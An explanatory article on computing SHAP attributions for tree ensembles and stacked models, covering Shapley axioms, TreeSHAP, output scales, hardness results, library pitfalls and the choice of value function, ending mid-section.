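# Explaining ensemble models with SHAP: tree ensembles, stacked models and their base learners

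## Tree ensembles, stacked models and Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 12%, against an average of 5%. SHAP divides the seven-point difference among the applicant's features, such as income, existing debts and age. Each feature's share, called its attribution, can be positive or negative. The shares follow the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with how people who gain by working together might split the proceeds.

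Many of the models that people want to explain this way are ensembles, which combine the outputs of several other models, called base learners. The base learners are most often decision trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, reported that four of the five machine-learning models most popular with data scientists involved trees. On all three of their medical datasets, an ensemble of trees also predicted better than a linear model or a neural network, but people can't interpret such an ensemble by reading it.

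### Trees and how to combine them

A decision tree is a flowchart in which each internal node tests one feature and each leaf holds a number. A prediction starts at the top node (the root), follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends at a leaf, whose number is the output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses a small example that scores disease risk from two symptoms. The root tests for fever and the nodes below it test for cough. The leaf for patients with both symptoms holds 80, and the other three leaves hold 0. If equal numbers of patients land in the four leaves, the average output is 20.

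A single large tree tends to fit noise in its training data as well as the real pattern. Averaging many trees cancels much of that error if the trees make different mistakes. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, made the trees differ in two ways. First, bagging trains each tree on its own random sample of the training rows, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the rows. Second, the algorithm considers only a small random subset of the features when it chooses the split at each node. The forest outputs the class that most trees pick or, for a numerical target, the average of the trees' outputs.

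Breiman also derived an upper bound on a forest's error, ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s measures how strongly the trees favour the right class on average and ρ is the average correlation between them. Less correlation means a lower bound, as long as the individual trees don't get much worse. In practice the gain was large. On a letter-recognition dataset the individual trees were wrong 19.8% of the time and the forest 3.5%, and the forest beat its own trees on all 19 datasets in that comparison. (Random feature selection weakens the individual trees, so a tree grown with every feature available would probably have narrowed the gap somewhat.)

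Gradient boosting grows its trees in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. With squared error, each new tree trains on the difference between the true value and the current prediction. Suppose a house sold for $300,000 and the first tree outputs $240,000. The second tree trains on the remaining $60,000. If it outputs $45,000, the total is $285,000 and the third tree trains on the remaining $15,000. For other measures of error, the algorithm in *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, a tutorial for the XGBoost library, uses the slope and curvature of the error at the current prediction.

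Forests and boosted trees therefore differ in training but end up as the same kind of object, a sum:

f(x) = b + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x)

Here b is a constant starting value and each f is one tree. In a forest, b is zero and each tree's output is multiplied by 1/k. In a boosted classifier, the sum is the raw margin, typically in log-odds, and a final step converts it into a probability. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide describes the same two stages.

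Stacking can combine models of any kind, such as a random forest, a boosted ensemble and a linear regression. A further model, the meta-learner, takes their predictions as inputs and produces the final output. A base learner that has memorised its training rows predicts those rows perfectly, so a meta-learner trained on such predictions would give it far too much weight. *Stacked Generalization* (Wolpert, 1992) avoided this by training the meta-learner on held-out predictions. The usual procedure is to split the data into, say, five parts, train each base learner on four of them and record its predictions for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every row a prediction from a model that did not train on it. The meta-learner trains on those predictions and the true answers. Practitioners then normally retrain the base learners on all the data.

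A stack has the same additive form as a forest if its meta-learner is a weighted sum, but not if its meta-learner is a set of boosted trees. The stack is much harder to explain in the second case.

### Why the path is not enough

In one small tree, the path seems to explain the prediction well: fever and cough are both present, so the output is 80. A boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth ten uses 1,000 paths and up to 10,000 tests for each prediction. The same feature can appear in hundreds of trees with different thresholds, raising the total in some and lowering it in others. The 400th tree holds corrections to the sum of the first 399, so a reader can learn very little about the target from its path alone.

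One solution is to turn each path into numbers and add them up across trees. Ando Saabas's heuristic follows the path and credits each change in the average output to the feature tested at that node. In the fever tree, the average rises from 20 to 40 after the fever test and then to 80 after the cough test. Fever therefore gets 20 and cough gets 40, even though the two symptoms have the same role in the model.

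Lundberg and colleagues then changed the tree so that cough adds 10 to the output with or without a fever. Cough now matters more, so training puts it at the root. The average output becomes 25, and a patient with both symptoms scores 90. The path method now gives fever 40 and lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25, even though cough has more influence than before.

The problem comes from the order of the tests. The symptom tested last gets the credit for completing the pair, and the order depends on how the tree happened to grow.

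### The Shapley value

Shapley values treat features as players in a game. A coalition S is a set of features that count as present while the others count as absent, and v(S) is the output for that coalition. Features join the coalition one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. This credit depends on the order in which features join, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

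For feature i among d features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out i. The last bracket is what i adds to S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley values for a two-feature game are simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both.

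| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

So A gets 6 and B gets 4.

The rule has four properties. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the output with all features present minus the output with none. Symmetry means that two features get the same attribution if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player property means that a feature that never changes the output gets zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each game.

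The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. The argument here follows Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Suppose a game has value 1 if every member of some team is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team are null players and get nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require the members to share the 1 equally. Every game in which the empty coalition has value 0 is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity determines the shares in all of them. The game above is the sum of 4 for A, 2 for B, and an extra 4 when both are present. Splitting the extra 4 evenly gives A a total of 6 and B a total of 4. These totals lose the information that 4 of the 10 came from the combination.

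In the fever tree, averaging over both orders gives fever and cough 30 points each. In the altered tree, cough gets 35 and fever stays at 30, so the feature that gained influence also gained credit. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first tree to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split, which mildly supports symmetry as an intuition about a very small tree, but little more.

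### One tree at a time

Linearity is the most useful of the four properties for ensembles. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on coalition sizes, not on the model's outputs, and a feature's contribution to a sum of trees is the sum of its contributions to each tree. One can therefore compute the attributions for each tree separately and add them to get the exact attributions for the whole sum.

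Suppose the game above came from two trees. The first tests only A and outputs 4 when A is present and 0 otherwise, so A gets 4 and B, a null player in this tree, gets 0. The second outputs 0 with neither feature or with A alone, 2 with B alone and 6 with both. Here A adds 0 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, an average of 2, while B adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, an average of 4. Summing each feature's values across the two trees gives 6 for A and 4 for B, as before.

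Calculating Shapley values separately for each tree replaces one infeasible calculation with many small ones. With 100 features, there are 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 10³⁰. A single tree of modest depth tests only a few features on any path, and any feature the tree doesn't use has a Shapley value of zero for that tree.

Adding the Shapley values of individual trees gives those of the ensemble only if the ensemble's output is a sum of the trees' outputs. In a boosted classifier, this is true of the raw margin but not of the probability computed from it. In a forest, it is true of the share of trees voting for a class but not of the winning class. Combining Shapley values across the base learners of a stack in the same way requires a linear meta-learner. The outputs assigned to each coalition of features must also add up across trees, as they do if they are averages of model outputs over the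 same data.

### What the formula leaves open

The hand-worked game began with four numbers, one for each coalition. A trained model directly gives only one of them, the output with every feature present. Most models cannot run with arbitrary gaps in their input, so someone has to choose a rule for what the output would be if, say, only income and age were known. This rule is called the value function, and Shapley's formula does not determine which one to use.

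Values for absent inputs can come from a reference dataset, an average over cases similar to the present one, or counts stored in the trees. These methods can give different attributions for the same prediction, and so can changing only the reference point. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. If absent inputs are set to 0, adding either input alone leaves the output at 0, so each gets ½. If the reference point is (1, 0) instead, the first input already has its reference value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both calculations are correct, but they use different reference points. The uniqueness result applies only after someone has chosen how to handle absent inputs.

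### From Shapley to TreeSHAP

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*, to assign a number to the prospect of playing a game. He used three axioms rather than four. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom already covers null players.

In 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin applied Shapley values to linear regression, which meant retraining the model on every subset of features. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko published a method in 2014 that avoids the retraining by sampling coalitions of features and filling in the absent ones from the training data. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick arrived at a nearly identical sampling scheme in 2016.

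Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing explanation methods, including these Shapley-based ones, share one form, in which a constant is added to one number per feature. Within that form, and for a fixed treatment of absent features, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature whose contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition must not lose credit. The path method breaks the last condition, called consistency. Their value function was the model's expected output given the features that are present, though their practical approximations often assumed that features are independent. They also called for faster methods for particular types of model.

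Within months, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced a first version of the tree algorithm now known as TreeSHAP in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, and they developed it further in their 2018 paper with Gabriel Erion. Its computing time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, rather than exponentially with the number of features. An XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth ten and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. The 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2020, added an option to treat features as independent and tools for combining many single explanations into a picture of the whole model. The method remains in active use, and version 3.3.0 of XGBoost (2026), released in July, broadened SHAP support for trees whose leaves hold several outputs.

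## Choosing which model output to explain

A boosted classifier that predicts loan default produces several outputs for the same applicant. The logistic function converts the raw margin m, in log-odds, into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and a cutoff converts the probability into a label such as "decline". Once the bank knows whether the applicant defaulted, it can also calculate a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. The usual choice is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome.

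SHAP can explain any of these outputs, but the attributions differ because each coalition of features has a different value under each output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows this with a logistic regression. In log-odds, the model's Shapley values follow directly from its coefficients and the average of each feature. The probability is a nonlinear function of the same inputs, so its Shapley values can't be calculated this way.

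### A worked example with two trees

Suppose a boosted classifier has two trees and two features, A and B, and the reference is a single case with a margin of −2. Replacing the reference value of A with the applicant's value adds 2.0 in tree 1 and 1.0 in tree 2. Replacing B adds 0.4 in tree 1 and 0.6 in tree 2. Each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other has been replaced, so these amounts are also the features' attributions in each tree. Summed across the trees, the attributions are 3 for A and 1 for B, and the applicant's margin is −2 + 3 + 1 = 2.

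To explain a different output, one converts the margin of every coalition first and then applies the Shapley formula to the converted numbers.

| Output | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of default | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.612 | 0.150 |
| Log loss, if the applicant defaulted | 2.127 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.127 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
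| Label, cutoff 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Label, cutoff 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

On the probability scale, the attributions add up to 0.762, the rise from 0.119 to 0.881, but the ratio of A to B changes from 3:1 to about 4:1. This is because the logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5 and flattens towards 0 and 1. Whichever is added first, A's contribution crosses the steep middle of the curve and B's falls on a flatter part.

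The loss attributions are negative because both features made the prediction more accurate. If the applicant had repaid the loan, the attributions would be +1.5 and +0.5. The sign therefore depends on the outcome as well as the model, which makes loss attributions useful for finding features that make a deployed model less accurate.

For the labels, by contrast, the credit depends on the bank's cutoff, even though the applicant and the trees are the same in both rows. With a cutoff of 0.5, A changes the label by itself and B never does, so A gets all the credit. With a cutoff of 0.8, the label changes only when both features are present, so each gets half.

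### Converting log-odds attributions to probability

Attributions calculated in log-odds, where the trees' outputs add up, can't be converted to probability attributions by applying the logistic function to each one. Doing so turns 3 into 0.953 and 1 into 0.731, which sum to 1.684, more than twice the actual rise in probability. A feature with an attribution of zero would get 0.5.

Another mistake is to calculate probability attributions for each tree as if it were the only one added to the reference margin, and then sum them across trees. That gives A 0.582 and B 0.179, rather than 0.612 and 0.150. Checking the total would not reveal the error here, because it is still correct, but only because the margins in this example are symmetric around zero.

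Lundberg and colleagues wrote that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output. Their tree method uses an approximation, which *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extended into the generalised rescale rule. For one reference case, the rule multiplies each log-odds attribution by the change in probability divided by the change in log-odds. Here that factor is 0.762/4, or about 0.190, so A gets 0.571 and B gets 0.190. The total is right, but the ratio is still 3:1, whereas the exact calculation gives about 4:1.

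With many reference cases, the rule uses a different factor for each and averages the results, so the ratio and the order of the features can both change. Chen and colleagues plotted attributions for a whole dataset on both scales and found that the order of the most important features differed.

Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the documentation for the Alibi explanation library, motivates the scaling with the slope of the curve at a single point, which works for small changes. In this example, the slope at the reference is 0.105, which would give A 0.315 and B 0.105. These total 0.420, but the actual rise is 0.762. The rescale rule avoids this shortfall by using the slope of the straight line between the two predictions.

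If a model has few features, one can skip the approximation and compute the probability for every coalition. With ten features, this takes 1,024 model runs per reference case.

The better scale depends on the reader's question. Someone debugging the trees will usually want log-odds, where the calculation is exact and a given change in a tree's output counts equally everywhere. Someone deciding whether a feature materially changed an applicant's risk will usually want probability. A feature that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability by 46 percentage points if it moves the log-odds from −1 to 1, but by only 0.6 points if it moves them from 5 to 7.

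### Why class labels are hard to explain

SHAP values for the label are also much harder to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for tree ensembles. If the output is a number, as in regression, an algorithm can compute background SHAP exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the output is a class label, the problem is NP-hard even with a single reference case, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

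In the proof, Marzouk and colleagues build a forest from a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. For m clauses, they build m trees, each of which outputs 1 if its clause holds and an extra feature equals 1. They then add m − 1 trees that always output 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees is m, so the forest outputs 1 only if all m clause trees do.

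The case to explain has the value 1 for every feature and the reference has 0, so each coalition corresponds to a truth assignment. The extra feature gets a positive attribution if some assignment satisfies the 3-SAT formula, and zero if none does. Any fast method for computing that attribution could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem remains hard even when the trees are small, because each clause tree needs to test only four features.

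If the same forest returned the number of trees voting 1, its attributions would be easy to compute. Each tree has at most 16 relevant coalitions, and because Shapley values are linear, the trees' attributions add up to the forest's. This does not work for a majority vote, because the effect of one tree's vote depends on all the others.

Fast explanations of boosted classifiers are consistent with the hardness result because they explain the margin. The margin is a sum of numbers, so for this purpose the classifier is a regression ensemble. XGBoost therefore falls under both the tractable and the hard cases of the theorem, depending on which output is explained. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), for example, treats XGBoost as a weighted vote, and converting the weighted total to a class makes the problem hard. Exact attributions for the probability are probably hard in the worst case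 too, since multiplying every leaf by a large constant makes the logistic curve almost as abrupt as a cutoff.

In random forests, the probability can be the additive output. Breiman's forest counts votes, but scikit-learn's averages the probabilities from its trees, so TreeSHAP can explain the scikit-learn forest's probability exactly, without log-odds or rescaling. The two voting rules usually agree on the class. *Optimized Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (2026) reports that in its experiments with scikit-learn forests grown on default settings, most trees gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 on all but one dataset. Rounding the trees' outputs and taking a majority vote made no practical difference to the classifications. It would still make a large difference to SHAP, because the winning class is hard to explain, whereas the average is easy.

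A bank that needs to explain a refusal can often explain the log-odds instead of the 0-or-1 label. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) compare the declined applicant with real applicants whose estimated risk was at or just below the cutoff, then divide the difference in log-odds among the features. This explains how far the applicant was from passing, which is normally more informative than the label.

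### Models with several outputs

A boosted classifier for three classes typically grows one tree per class in each round, and each class has its own margin. The softmax function converts the three margins into probabilities that sum to 1. SHAP produces one set of attributions per class, so a prediction with four features has twelve attributions.

SHAP values for a single class's margin can be misleading because the softmax depends only on differences between margins. If a feature adds 1 to the margin of class X and 3 to the margin of class Y, its attribution for X is positive, yet it makes X less likely relative to Y. Subtracting Y's attributions from X's solves this problem because, by linearity, the differences are the exact attributions for the log-odds of X against Y.

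*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proved that no single set of attributions can cover all of a model's outputs together and satisfy the Shapley axioms. If efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity apply to a vector of outputs, the only possible rule is to compute ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. The uniqueness argument from cooperative games fixes every feature's share of each output, so credit can't move from one output to another. A chart can still show attributions averaged over classes, but the average is a summary and doesn't inherit the axioms.

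In a vector-leaf tree, each leaf holds one number per output, so a single tree can serve every class or target. The model still sums the trees separately for each output, and TreeSHAP applies to each output in turn. XGBoost 3.3.0 computes exact attributions and exact interaction values for these trees on CPUs and GPUs, although its developers still describe vector-leaf trees as under active development.

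### Checking the numbers

Most people compute these attributions with shap, a Python library, or with the functions built into XGBoost. By default, shap explains the raw output of the trees, which is log-odds for an XGBoost binary classifier and probability for a scikit-learn random forest. An attribution of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 1.35 in the first case and adds 30 percentage points in the second. Charts for the two models can look alike even though their axes have different units.

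The base value plus the attributions should equal the chosen output. According to SHAP's documentation, this is not necessarily what the model's `predict` or `predict_proba` function returns. For an XGBoost classifier, one should compare the sum with the model's margin, or apply the logistic function to the whole sum and compare the result with the predicted probability. The library checks the sum automatically only when it explains the margin. The probability and log-loss options, which both require background SHAP, need a manual check.

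Attributions and predictions can disagree because they use different sets of trees, even when both calculations are correct. According to XGBoost's prediction guide, if training stopped early, the scikit-learn interface predicts with the trees up to the best round, while the native Python interface uses all of them. Rounding can cause smaller mismatches, especially in deep trees. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) also list two false alarms that version 0.47.1 fixed in March 2025, one caused by overly tight tolerances and the other by an integer overflow.

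The sum can also match when the explanation is wrong, as in the tree-by-tree probability example. SHAP also works from its own copy of the model, and an error in the copy can affect the base value and the attributions together. Comparing the copy's predictions with the original model's can catch this error. SHAP's example for custom tree models makes this comparison and requires the predictions to differ by less than 0.0001.

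In background SHAP, the base value should equal the model's average output over the background data, computed on the scale being explained. Averaging on another scale and converting the result gives a different number. Sudjianto and Burakov use two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. The average log-odds is 2, which converts to a probability of 0.88, but the average probability is 0.74, which converts to log-odds of 1.05. XGBoost's `base_score` parameter is the constant added to the trees, not the average prediction.

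This constant has also caused errors in multi-class models. XGBoost's *3.1.0* notes (2025) describe a change from storing it as a single number to storing it as a vector. A patch the following month corrected how SHAP matched the vector's entries to classes, according to XGBoost's *3.1.3 Patch Release* notes (2026). In May 2026, shap 0.52.0 fixed a related error in its GPU code that had made the sums wrong for multi-class models.

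**The array shape.** The same attributions come in different layouts. For n rows, d features and K classes:

| Model and software | Shape | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost binary classifier, in shap | n × d | log-odds |
| scikit-learn forest with two classes, in shap | n × d × 2 | probability |
| XGBoost with K classes, in shap | n × d × K | margin for each class |
| XGBoost with K classes, in R | n × K × (d + 1) | margin for each class |

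The extra column in R holds the base value. XGBoost's R tests, hosted by the R Project (2025), check that each row, including that column, sums to the class's margin to within 0.00001. The shap library returns the base value separately.

Old code may run without an error but plot the wrong values. Before version 0.45, released in March 2024, shap returned a list with one array per class, so `shap_values[1]` selected the second class. It now returns a single array, so the same expression selects the second row of data.

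A missing value in the data is different from an absent feature in a coalition, because a feature can be present with "missing" as its value. XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each split, and the explainer has to follow the same branches as the model. Version 0.47.1 of shap fixed incorrect attributions for missing data with newer versions of scikit-learn, and version 0.52.0 fixed the routing for XGBoost models on GPUs.

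A categorical split sends a set of categories, such as three out of ten regions, down one branch. An explainer that reads it as a numerical threshold will follow the wrong path. shap's main C++ code has supported these splits only since version 0.49, released in October 2025. XGBoost 3.1 began saving the category codes inside the model, so that "north" can't be category 2 in training and category 5 in prediction. XGBoost 3.3.0 then turned categorical support on by default. Someone who upgrades XGBoost but keeps an old version of shap could therefore get splits that the explainer can't handle.

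As of December 2026, the current releases are XGBoost 3.3.0 and shap 0.52.0. According to its release notes, the release candidate for shap 0.53.0 adds GPU support for categorical splits in LightGBM, another boosting library. It also adds tests to check that CPU and GPU attributions agree for categorical features. After any upgrade, it is sensible to explain a few saved rows again, including some with missing values and rare categories, and compare the results with the old ones.

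## Choosing what it means for a feature to be absent

The value function gives the model's output when some features, such as an applicant's age, are absent. Four value functions are in common use.

### Four value functions

In the formulas below, x is the case to explain and S is the coalition of present features. The expression f(xₛ, z₋ₛ) is the model's output for a row that takes the features in S from x and the rest from another row, z.

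Single-baseline SHAP fills every gap from one reference case r:

v(S) = f(xₛ, r₋ₛ)

SHAP explains why the model's output for a case x differs from its output for a reference case r. The reference could be a real person, such as an applicant whose loan the bank approved, or an invented case with average feature values.

Background SHAP does the same with each of n reference rows and averages the outputs:

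v(S) = (1/n) × Σ f(xₛ, z₋ₛ), summed over the n rows z

With a reference group as the baseline, SHAP explains why the output for x differs from the group's average output. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on series of models showed that the resulting attributions are the average of the single-baseline attributions for the rows in that group.

Conditional SHAP uses only cases that resemble x on the present features:

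v(S) = E[ f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

Here X is a random case from the population and E is the average. This version explains how much each feature's value changes the output someone should expect from the model. If an applicant's income is present and their age is absent, the average runs over the ages of people with that income, not over everyone's ages.

Path-dependent SHAP uses the numbers of training rows that reached each node of a tree. As *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes it, a split on a present feature sends x down its usual branch, while a split on an absent feature averages the two branches according to their shares of the training rows. For one tree, this gives

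v(S) = Σ (leaf value) × (product of the branch shares at splits on absent features)

where the sum runs over the leaves that x can still reach given its present features. The values for an ensemble are the sums of the values for its trees. This rule doesn't answer a simple question of its own. Its inventors meant it as a fast estimate of conditional SHAP.

If the features are independent and the reference rows represent the same population, background, conditional and path-dependent SHAP agree. Real datasets rarely have independent features, so the choice usually matters.

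### Two trees for one function

Suppose a dataset has 100 rows and two yes/no features, A and B:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 40 | 10 |
| A = 1 | 10 | 40 |

The features are positively correlated. Of the 50 rows with B = 1, 40 also have A = 1. The model outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.4. For the row (1,1) it outputs 1, and the difference of 0.6 from the average is divided between A and B.

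Two different trees compute this function. One tests A at the root, then B if A = 1. The other tests B at the root, then A if B = 1.

In the tree that starts with A, if only A is present, the row follows the A = 1 branch. Fifty training rows went that way and 40 of them reached the leaf that holds 1, so the path-dependent value is 0.8. If only B is present, the method averages the two branches of the root split, each with weight 0.5. The A = 0 branch gives 0 and the A = 1 branch gives 1 (because B = 1), so the value is 0.5.

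A therefore adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, an average of 0.45. B adds 0.1 or 0.2, an average of 0.15. With the other tree, A averages 0.15 and B averages 0.45.

| Value function | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, A at the root | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, B at the root | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
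| Background, either tree | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Single baseline (0,0), either tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lopsided results come from the counts. In the tree that starts with A, the counts below the root cover only rows with A = 1, so they reflect the link between the features, and 0.8 is the correct conditional average. The counts at the root cover all 100 rows, so they give A = 1 a weight of 0.5, even though 80% of the rows with B = 1 have A = 1. Path-dependent SHAP therefore accounts for the correlation in one direction but not the other, and the tree's layout determines which.

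Background and conditional SHAP depend only on the model's outputs and the data, so each gives the same answer for both trees. The two methods also agree with each other here, but only because the data and the function treat A and B alike. Their values for the one-feature coalitions differ (0.5 and 0.8).

Background SHAP's 0.30 for A is the average of the single-baseline results over the 100 background rows. A gets 0.5 against the 40 rows with (0,0), 1 against the 10 rows with (0,1), and 0 against the other 50, which already have A = 1. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, and the same calculation gives 0.30 for B.

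Training produces only one of the two trees, but the other is still relevant if the algorithm could easily have produced it instead. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this. The model has two features, X₁ and X₂, between −1 and 1. It outputs 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, it outputs 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. A tree that splits on X₂ first needs three leaves to compute this, and a tree that splits on X₁ first needs four.

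Filom and colleagues chose the shares of the data in each region so that the two possible first splits were almost equally good. Splitting on X₂ leaves a variance of 0.160 within the branches, and splitting on X₁ leaves 0.158. Now consider the 27% of the data for which the model outputs 1, against an average of 1.74. Their numbers imply these attributions:

| Method | X₁ gets | X₂ gets |
|---|---|---|
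| Path-dependent, X₂ at the root | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Path-dependent, X₁ at the root | −0.29 | −0.45 |
| Background, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

For more than a quarter of the data, the most important feature depends on which tree is used, even though the model's outputs stay the same. More training data would not fix this, because the counts would converge to the same proportions. Filom and colleagues worked at Discover, a US lender, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell declined applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent SHAP, those factors could depend on which of two nearly tied splits the training algorithm chose. This example has only one tree, and in an ensemble of hundreds some of the effect probably averages out because different trees start with different features.

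Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, measured the error in a whole forest. They simulated 10,000 rows with five normally distributed features, gave every pair a correlation of 0.7, and trained a random forest to predict a weighted sum of the features. Because they knew the distribution of the data, they could calculate the forest's true conditional SHAP values by simulation. They compared these with the values from path-dependent SHAP and from their own estimator, Leaf. For each leaf in a tree, this estimator counts all the rows that satisfy the leaf's conditions on the present features, including rows that end up in other leaves.

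On 1,000 new rows, the relative errors for the five features summed to an average of 3.31 for path-dependent SHAP and 0.90 for Leaf, or about 66% and 18% of the true value per feature. The errors affected the rankings less. Path-dependent SHAP recovered 86% of the features with the three highest or lowest values and Leaf recovered 94%, but choosing three of the five features at random would recover 60%. When Amoukou and colleagues varied the correlation from 0 to 0.99, path-dependent SHAP did well with independent features but fell behind Leaf as the correlation rose.

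Relative error can be very large when the true attribution is close to zero, so the 66% may overstate the practical problem. The comparison also uses conditional SHAP as the ground truth. It is good evidence that path-dependent SHAP estimates conditional SHAP badly when features are correlated, but not that conditional SHAP is the right thing to estimate.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

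A different model, applied to the same 100 rows, outputs the value of A and ignores B. It outputs 1 for the row (1,1), and its average output is 0.5.

| Value function | Neither | A only | B only | Both | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Conditional SHAP gives B almost a third of the credit, although changing B would never change the output. It does so because B = 1 raises the chance that A = 1 from 50% to 80%, and so raises the expected output too. (Path-dependent SHAP can give either answer. A tree that tests only A gives 0.50 and 0, whereas a tree that pointlessly tests B first gives 0.35 and 0.15.)

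This does not break the null-player property, because the property applies to the game and not to the model. The property gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition it joins. In the conditional game, adding B to the empty coalition raises the value from 0.5 to 0.8, so B is not a null player.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats this as a reason to reject conditional SHAP. In its example, the two features are always equal and the model again uses only one, but conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them.

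Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Someone who observes that B = 1 learns something about A, but typing B = 1 into the model's input does not change the input for A. They therefore separate a person's real characteristics from the numbers that go into the model. The real characteristics may cause one another or share a common cause, and usually nobody knows the details, but only the inputs cause the model's output.

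On this view, v(S) should be the average output after someone sets the present inputs to their values in x and leaves the others alone. The absent inputs then keep their joint distribution, including any correlations among themselves, but no longer depend on the present inputs. This average is the background value function. The argument is easy to apply because it requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

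It also reverses Lundberg and Lee's original justification for SHAP. They wanted the conditional average and assumed that features were independent only to approximate it. Janzing and colleagues concluded that this approximation was the right quantity, so estimating the conditional average more accurately would make SHAP worse.

They supported this with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings. They took the correct attribution for a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, and background SHAP came closer to this than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model, that formula is the definition of background SHAP, so the experiments could not have favoured conditional SHAP. The experiments do show that conditional SHAP can give very different attributions from the formula, but the causal argument has to be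 judged without them.

### Combinations that never occur

Defenders of conditional SHAP object that background SHAP runs the model on cases that can't exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which a coalition fixes a person's marital status as "never married" and the reference row supplies "husband" as their relationship. A categorical feature such as region can cause similar trouble if it is stored as several 0-or-1 columns that join coalitions separately, because a mixed row can then place someone in two regions or in none.

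Treating the columns as one feature, present or absent together, avoids the second problem. Amoukou and colleagues recommend this for conditional SHAP as well. They showed that the columns' separate attributions do not generally sum to the attribution of the original feature, and in their simulated example the sum often had the wrong sign.

Impossible cases matter because training gives a model no reason to behave sensibly on them. Suppose the dataset contains only the rows (0,0) and (1,1), in equal numbers. A model that outputs A, a model that outputs B, and a model that outputs "A and B" make identical predictions on every row. For the row (1,1), they get these attributions:

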